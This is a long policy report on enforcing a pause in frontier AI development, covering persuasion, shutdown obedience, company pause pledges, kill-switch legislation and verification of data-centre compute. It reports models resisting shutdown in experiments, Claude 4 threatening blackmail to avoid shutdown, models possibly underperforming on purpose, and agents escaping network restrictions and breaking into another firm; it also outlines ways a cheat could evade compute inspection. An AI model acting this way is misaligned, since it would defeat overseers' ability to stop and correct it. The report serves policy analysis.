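Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though by then the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A shift that lasts a few weeks could still block a vote on a pause, but maintaining or overturning a ten-year pause would take many conversations.

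Hackenburg and colleagues tested paid survey participants, whereas ministers have staff and usually know more about the issue. AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among better-informed people, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed. AI's power to persuade the public in text is well measured, but applying those results to officials is an extrapolation. Supporters of a pause could use the same tools, unless the companies that supply the tools decide not to let their models argue for a pause.

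### Whether AI systems obey a stop order

A company can normally stop a model without its cooperation, by cutting off its power or its access to chips. If AI agents run the research or the data centre, and human orders reach the machines only through them, the agents' obedience matters more. It also matters if the operator doesn't know what its agents are doing, as was the case at OpenAI in July.

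The philosopher David Thorstad reviews the evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In the most comprehensive experiment he found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that moving to the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with the shutdown reduced this rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. With the most forceful wording, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 percent.

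In a 2025 experiment, Claude 4 learned from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Critics think the maths experiment is better evidence of unclear instructions than of a will to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting once researchers told it that complying with the shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single kind of task with no serious harm at stake, and that persistent resistance came mainly from one model.

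There is also a theoretical reason to expect resistance. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on, so it may try to avoid being switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more precise version of this claim. Under his assumptions, a system that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the system cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Developers could try to make this false by training systems to avoid such tampering. Thorstad objects to the general argument on the grounds that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on could conflict with some of them.

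For enforcing a pause, what a model does matters more than why. An agent that continues a forbidden training run breaks the pause even if it only misinterpreted the order. The DeepMind result is reassuring because making an order clearer takes almost no effort. But the researchers clarified the instructions after seeing the model misinterpret them, and an operator might not get a second attempt.

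### Losing the ability to judge

The failures described so far could happen in a single week. In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn of gradual disempowerment, which would happen over many years. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI systems can do most of the work, that need weakens. People could then gradually lose influence, even if no AI system disobeyed and every step looked sensible at the time. Barnett cites the paper in his warning about society's dependence on AI.

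Reliance on AI could weaken a pause because fewer officials would be able to judge the evidence without asking a model, and the public would have less power to insist on a pause. For example, a government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters who wanted those companies to pause development.

Military use shows how quickly dependence on AI can develop. Kahn and colleagues recount that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven, needed only twenty people to match the performance of a unit that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. The army gains a great deal from this, but twenty people couldn't do the work themselves if they had to switch the system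 off.

Gradual disempowerment remains a conjecture, and nobody has measured an institution losing its judgement in this way. The Korean diary study is suggestive but provides little evidence about ministries. Institutions have also handed over skills harmlessly before. Finance ministries, for example, no longer do sums by hand but can still judge a budget. However, while anyone can check a calculator's answer, a forecast of what next year's model will be able to do may be impossible to check until that model exists.

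### What AI could improve

Officials might not decide better without AI. In 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. People who are tired or frightened, or who have a stake in the answer, can ignore a correct warning about AI in the same way.

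AI seems hardest to replace in monitoring. An automated tool raised the alert that preceded OpenAI's discovery in July, and a monitor that could interpret its input might have raised it sooner. No government could hire enough people to read the records of every agent in a large data centre, so AI systems would do some of that reading under any pause that let existing models keep running.

Forecasting systems could also be useful, because officials can check their record on questions that resolve within weeks. That record would be weaker evidence of how well they can forecast a takeoff, which has no precedent. In negotiations, a model could draft a hundred versions of an inspection clause and search each one for loopholes, perhaps finding terms that neither side's diplomats had considered. Each government might then suspect that the other's model had produced a clause with a hidden loophole,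 and both would want their own experts to read the draft. These benefits are largely conjecture too.

AI persuasion might even leave the public better informed. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders. Others were far less accurate, so the benefit would depend on which models people talked to.

### Deciding in advance

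A government could avoid some of these problems by deciding before a crisis what would trigger a pause. For example, a law might require training to stop within seven days if a model passed a certain test of AI research ability. Nobody would then have to win the argument for a pause that week, and opponents would have less time to use AI to change minds. A slanted briefing would also do less damage if the trigger depended on a published test result.

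Choosing the test is difficult. Barnett supports tracking AI capabilities, but points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Any red line will therefore be partly a guess. A model might also underperform on purpose, as the peer-preservation experiments suggest some can.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose one new model in twenty is dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is really dangerous would be

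$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$

About two in three alarms would be false. That could still be acceptable if missing a real danger would be catastrophic, but after several expensive pauses over safe models, officials would come under pressure to raise the threshold. A law could instead base a pause on events that are easier to establish, such as a company's failure to report within two days that its agents had broken into another firm's computers. Such triggers would cause fewer false alarms, but they would work only after something had gone wrong.

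Independent advice would help guard against slanted evidence. The easiest way to get it is to use models from several developers, but these are trained on much of the same text and may share blind spots. If models tend to protect one another, a second model might not expose the first. Officials could test whether models leave out bad results by planting a few in the file and checking whether the summary mentions them. Barnett also suggests outside audits, interviews with company staff and resident inspectors like those at nuclear power plants. These would give officials evidence that no model had summarised.

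Agencies would also need people who can still work without AI. A ministry could have staff write one briefing in ten themselves and compare it with a model's version, which would preserve the skill and show where the model tends to go wrong. This would be slow and expensive, and budget officials would be tempted to cut it after a few years without problems. General suspicion of machines is not a substitute for this practice, since the Vincennes crew had that suspicion and still shot down an airliner.

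All of these remedies still depend on people to interpret the evidence. In some of the failures that the AI Futures Project imagines for Plan A, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies or officials approve a risky system because they want the plan to succeed. Company leaders have a similar bias because, as Barnett observes, the industry selects people who believe in the benefits of advanced AI. An automatic trigger limits their discretion when the decision is made, but someone still has to write the test, run it and certify the result.

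A government could at least make a warning harder to ignore with a rule that stops training unless a named official publishes the reasons and evidence for continuing. Outside experts could then challenge the official's case, and the official would be easier to blame afterwards. An official determined to continue could still find reasons, or ask a model to write them.

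## Company promises and government orders to stop

AI companies themselves initiated every pause in their frontier training that became public in 2026. They could therefore decide what to stop, when to start again and how much to tell outsiders.

### Why a promise to pause is weak

Suppose four AI companies are about equally strong, and a six-week pause would cost each $600 million in sales. Each company that pauses also makes a disaster a little less likely, which is worth $300 million to each of the four. A company that pauses alone loses $300 million overall. If all four pause, each gains $600 million. But a company that keeps training while the other three pause gains $900 million, so each has a reason to keep training. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI labs in July.

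In practice, a company that pauses alone may be in a worse position. If a rival builds an equally dangerous model a few weeks later, the pause has hardly made anyone safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage reposted on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

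Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The policy is the company's own set of rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and would instead publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

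Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing its development. Amodei's later essays explain why he thinks it would be a mistake for one company to slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company that doesn't build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, because they copy whatever attracts recruits and customers. A company that has fallen behind has less of this influence.

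In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose Anthropic believes advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make things worse. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every laboratory can reason the same way. If four companies each give themselves 80 percent and the others 60, all four keep going, even though at most one of them can be right.

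Anthropic also no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. The promise would matter most in a close race, because that is when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

Anthropic has changed its position several times since February. In June it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay that ends with a call for a slowdown, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes as a coordinated and verified pause. By November the company was delaying a training run without waiting for its rivals. Some of these changes strengthened its commitments and others weakened them, but Anthropic could make all of them on its own authority. Amodei still promises that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out in time.

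### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. By the end of July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the incident forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. On August 18, OpenAI said it had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and software rewards it for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

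A second incident led to a broader pause. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference in which those models use tools. This was the only pause of the year that openly extended to inference.

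Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. In an August 31 post, the company disclosed that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

Amodei announced the last of the four pauses on November 30. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January so that it had time to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company's smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and planned to move more than a hundred others. According to Amodei, this pause did not follow an incident, unlike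 the earlier ones.

| Pause | What stopped | What went on | Who decided | How long | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare the latest models for release; the largest planned run | Service to customers; preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship | OpenAI | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | OpenAI named no outside checker |
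| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Service to customers | OpenAI | No end date announced with the pause | OpenAI named no outside checker |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning environments | Other training; product releases | Anthropic | Several weeks for the environments | METR was studying the company's pace of development from August, not auditing the pause |
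| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects; safety work; sales of existing models | Anthropic | At least six weeks, with a possible extension | Evaluators inside the company might be able to; Anthropic's prospectus also mentioned a delay |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended. The company had said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI, writing on November 30, said it had paused in September at a "real competitive cost". The pause could have been over by then or still partly in force, and the report gives no date for a restart. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models during the autumn. These releases don't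 show whether the pause had ended, since a company can release a model that it finished training before a pause.

Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to check from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog hostile to the company, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training anyway. If so, the chips would be as busy as ever, and the delay would be an ordinary gap in the schedule.

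Some evidence counts against this suspicion. Tech Trenches reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on October 26, already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the weights. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes the company moved something. Staff who knew the delay was fake could also say so. But outsiders can't learn from the prospectus or a possible whistleblower what the company did with its chips during the delay.

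Even a complete six-week stop would be small beside the speed of recent progress. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks of a 52-week year and kept up that pace for the rest, the year's progress would still be

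$2 \times \frac{46}{52} \approx 1.8$

times what it was at the old speed. METR's own range for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. According to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. A short pause may cost a company less than Amodei suggests, particularly if customers reward it for looking careful. That would make short pauses easier to repeat, but this is little evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

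### Evaluators inside the companies

Laboratory employees have asked for better tools than promises. Their July 2026 open letter eventually had 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed early, and nearly half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. The signatories warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Some went further than the letter, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

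Amodei's September essay proposed that each frontier company let a team of independent evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei based the idea on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to the proposal at once, and OpenAI soon did the same.

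METR's review of Anthropic gives an idea of how an outside check on a pause might work. The researchers looked at internal data and interviewed staff to estimate the company's speed, which nobody could have done from public information. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the work ran from August 12 to October 29. The blog also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of the argument on trust. Checking a pause would require other records, such as logs of what ran on which chips.

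According to thezvi, the AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because even a company with nothing to hide has trade secrets to protect. An evaluator invited by a company also depends on it for continued access. A law could end that dependence by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators, as Amodei wants. An evaluator who finds that a paused run has restarted can report it but can't stop it. In his second essay, Amodei also calls for regulators with the power to act on what evaluators find.

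### Agreements between companies

If every company pauses at once, none of them loses ground to the others. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to arrange this once a model shows dangerous abilities. In the loosest version, only public pressure makes developers pause. In another, developers agree in advance on the conditions for a pause. In a tighter version, one auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

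Antitrust law is an obstacle to the two versions that rest on an agreement, because it is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, for example by making less of a product. A joint pause on better models looks much like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public.

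A court might treat a narrow, temporary safety agreement more leniently, but companies don't know in advance whether it will. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing or sharing information about risks. He wants antitrust policy to allow such cooperation without giving up its main principles. Amodei also acknowledges the problem and says that some forms of coordination will need government support.

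A legal duty to pause would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. It would also bind companies that refuse to join one. But it needs a government that is willing to act. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's first essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump responded to the essay by rejecting a slowdown, on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins.

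Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary. ETV Bharat reported in September that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement. But it doesn't solve the problem of the four companies, because Meta's delay did not oblige anyone else to wait and Meta could end it at any time.

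### The proposals of November 30

Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, appeared on the same day. Both would make further progress depend on better safeguards, and neither proposes a complete halt. Amodei wants a law, whereas OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on shared standards.

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every company. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. That power would come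 closest to a compulsory pause, and it would cover even a model that a company kept for its own research.

Amodei prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities over limits on compute. A model that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety could not proceed. Better training methods would not gradually weaken this kind of limit. However, an agency can measure a model's abilities only after some training has taken place, so an order to block training would rest on a forecast or on tests of a partly trained model. He doesn't suggest any values for the thresholds.

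His most specific idea is to limit how fast AI can build its own successors. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The company released Opus 5 in late July and Opus 5.5 about two months later, on September 22. A wait of 60 to 90 days could take up that whole gap, and a 14-day wait about a quarter of it, though the longer wait would apply only to large jumps in ability.

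The exemption may be hard to police. A model that helps researchers monitor AI systems might also discover a better way to train them, and the company itself decides how to classify its research. Tech Trenches complains that the essay does not say who, if anyone, checks the 14 days or logs the jobs that involved the new model. Diario TI describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could end this measure as easily as it dropped its earlier pledge.

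Altman and Brockman base OpenAI's proposal on a different worry, that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too intelligent to understand. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The criteria for going beyond the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

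To measure intelligence, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$ to the $N$ words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

$\left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$

A model that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive words would have a perplexity of 4, roughly as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better, so a limit on intelligence would set a perplexity that no model may go below.

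Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports several weaknesses in the proposal, some of which Pachocki concedes. Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could keep its models' perplexity above the minimum while they became much better at research. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because the company computes them with internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

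That criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores even though they are commercially sensitive, and Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure. But the scores are of little use for enforcement if only the model's owner can compute them.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei's plan from the opposite side, arguing that it depends entirely on the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his complaint that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials with the power to switch it off. Le Pogam also suspects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. Limiting the law to frontier companies spares small firms, but not a challenger that is about to catch up.

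It is also unclear which law Anthropic wants. Tech Trenches cites an October Politico report on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be stopped, and it would have to persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An official would need far stronger evidence under the draft than under the essay's principles. Requiring a judge's approval would also partly answer Le Pogam's worry about unchecked officials, but it would slow the response.

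### Powers to order a stop

The US government can already force a model out of service in some circumstances, as it did with its export control order in June. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, would create a power specifically for this purpose (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off.

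According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, before an order could be issued, the secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from monitors or gaining access to its own weights, and unintended AI conduct causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by restricting access or disabling one ability. The company would carry out the order, keep the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then check compliance by audit or inspection.

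The bill takes dependence on AI into account. Developers might have to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which would make an order to stop less disruptive for a hospital or a ministry. Officials would find it easier to give such an order if they knew the work could continue.

However, the bill has large gaps as a way to enforce a pause. It covers a system only if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, outside users can reach it, and it brings in at least $500 million a year. A model that a company uses only for its own research would apparently not be covered. Yet Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the incident that prompted the bill involved experimental models.

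The cost threshold might also miss capable models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run, for example, would take a single H100 chip about 7 million hours. Even at $5 an hour, a high estimate, that comes to $35 million. Research and failed runs would add to the cost, but better methods will keep lowering it.

The fines are modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Reason gives a maximum of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. OpenAI's revenue was about $110 million a day in the summer, so the larger fine would take less than a fifth of it. A company would probably obey anyway, to avoid prosecution or the loss of government contracts, but the fine alone might not be enough if the company believed it was weeks from a decisive lead.

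Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were very unlikely to be able to use such a law in time to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. The July break-in supports his point about speed, since it was over before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. That objection matters less for a pause on training, which depends less on reacting within hours. The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

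Congress does not seem to have passed the bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on November 30 that federal AI legislation had largely stalled. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January and their leaders want AI legislation, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

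The European Commission already has broader powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules with fines, generally up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the highest fine in the American bill.

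These powers concern the European market, however. A developer could comply by withdrawing its model from Europe while continuing to train the next one in the United States. Losing European customers would hurt the company and might be enough to make it negotiate, but the Commission would have no inspectors in American data centres.

American states have so far relied mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. The penalties are fines, and neither law sets up a regulator to approve training runs. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, which suggests that a company can comply without including its more ambitious promises in the framework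 the law requires. State laws could still become stricter if Congress does not override them. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, though according to Tech Trenches the October draft would have overridden some state rules.

The federal government's main step this autumn was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei sees it as support for the kind of access Anthropic has given its evaluators. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If an auditor found that a company had broken a promise to pause, the board could order the company to stop, but the accord gives the government no power to overrule a board that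 preferred to continue.

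## Checking that chips run existing models and do not train new ones

To check whether a company has kept a promise to pause, an auditor has to find out what its chips are doing. This is hard because most proposals let data centres keep running existing models for hospitals, ministries and programmers, so inspectors have to detect forbidden training amid permitted inference. They can't read all the traffic, because it contains patients' records, trade secrets and, in some buildings, military plans. Inspectors from a rival state also have to look for cheating by an operator who must treat them as possible spies.

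Power readings are of limited use to inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that if a state wanted to mislead inspectors, it would be hard to tell what its chips were doing from signs such as power consumption. For instance, an operator could run pointless calculations during a training run so that its power use looked like that of running an existing model.

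The traffic between chips is a better clue to whether they are training a model or running one. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that in training, every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips have to work as one machine. In inference, a small group of chips that holds one copy of the model can answer a request by itself, so only the request and the answer have to pass between the group and the outside.

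### Limiting what a group of chips can send

Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips keep its fast internal connections while restricting its link to the outside. The link would be fast enough for text but too slow for gradients, the corrections to the weights that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables, but they would not need to read any traffic or see anyone's code.

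DeepSeek-V4-Pro can serve as an example. Suppose each group may send 10 megabytes a second. A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes, so the link could carry five million tokens a second, which is plenty. A correction to each of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, at one byte apiece, would take

$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{7} \text{ bytes per second}} = 1.6 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 44 \text{ hours}$

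Ten thousand corrections would take fifty years.

A cheat would use distributed training instead of the standard method. In distributed training, groups of chips work separately and exchange only occasional, compressed updates. If a cheat compressed each update a hundredfold and sent one after every five minutes of work, each transfer would take about 27 minutes, which would slow training to roughly a sixth of its normal speed but not stop it. There is little public evidence on whether such methods work for a frontier model spread over thousands of groups, but Scher and Thiergart expect them to become good enough for a determined state.

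This check also becomes weaker the later a pause begins, as more customers come to rely on models that need a lot of bandwidth. A narrow link is enough for text, but generating video or operating a computer from images of its screen takes much more capacity. Any capacity that inspectors allow for these uses can also be used for prohibited training.

### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

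A more thorough system would record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of MIRI, describes one in detail. It was published as a draft so that specialists could point out its mistakes. The system is meant for rival states with the best hackers in the world. Cankaya wants it to fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet shown that it can meet these targets.

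Suppose a hospital clerk asks a model to summarise a patient's file. The request travels to the chips through a cable on which the inspectors have installed a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The tap computes a hash of the request, a short code derived from the data, without interpreting the contents. Changing one letter of the file would change the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The tap also hashes the model's answer.

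The tap then sends the hashes to the inspectors through a simple glass splitter, which gives the operator an identical copy. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap is sending nothing else. The operator's equipment also re-emits the signal, which removes any message the tap might have hidden in the timing of its pulses. The patient's file never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

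The operator stores the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of it was. The entry for the clerk's request might name the model and describe the job as answering a prompt. The operator can't replace the stored traffic with more innocent-looking data without detection, because the replacement would not match the hash that the inspectors already hold.

Weeks or months later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to feed the original data into a sealed room inside its data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set reassembles the clerk's request, runs the declared model on it again and compares the result with the recorded answer. Software then checks whether the model was on the approved list, whether the job was inference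 and whether anyone had used the model for a forbidden purpose.

If all three sets of computers produce the same result, a very short summary leaves the room, such as a list of the hashes that passed. An operator that can't produce data to match a hash fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer from the recorded one, either the operator misdescribed the job or something broke, and an investigation follows. If the three sets' results differ, nothing leaves the room until someone finds out why.

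Rival states have never managed to build a computer that both sides trust, although putting one in the room would be simpler. Cankaya points out that arms control researchers have tried for thirty years to make electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Attackers can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, and the change is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. His design therefore requires both sides to trust only parts such as the glass splitter, which anyone can examine under an ordinary microscope because it contains no electronics.

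Re-running a job exactly is difficult because computers round their results. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. AI chips add up millions of numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are handling at once, so an honest re-run may differ slightly from the original. Cankaya proposes making the operator record the details that determine the order. Most of these details rarely change, and the number of requests in each batch is a single figure.

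### What the samples can prove

The inspectors can check only a tiny share of the traffic, but a small random sample is surprisingly powerful. If a fraction $p$ of all jobs are false and the inspectors check $n$ of them, the chance that they find at least one is

$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$

Inspectors who check 3,000 jobs have a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who has misdescribed one job in a thousand. A larger data centre doesn't need more checks, because the chance depends only on the number of checks and the share of jobs misdescribed.

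A cheat who stayed below that level could train only slowly. In a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, a thousandth of the work is equivalent to the output of 100 chips, which would need almost eight years to repeat V4-Pro's main training run. The inspectors could take a fresh sample of 3,000 every month during that time.

Software bugs and stray flipped bits can make an honest job fail to reproduce. If that happened to one honest job in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three mismatches, as many as if the operator were secretly misusing a thousandth of its chips. Cankaya fears that a cheat could dismiss real violations as malfunctions, and that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as a violation. He wants engineers to learn what typical false alarms look like before anyone relies on the system, and he wants the two sides to agree in advance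 how much more the operator must reveal after a mismatch.

A successful re-run also proves only that the operator described a job truthfully. Inspectors can re-run training steps too, so they need a way to recognise training. The size of a job helps. To reproduce a million tokens of V4-Pro's output, inspectors need the approved model, its software, at most about 2 megabytes of text and around $10^{17}$ operations. The model's main training run used 33 trillion tokens, or about 66 terabytes of text, and nearly $10^{25}$ operations. That is 33 million times as much data and 100 million times as much computing. The rules could set a limit for a single job between these two sizes.

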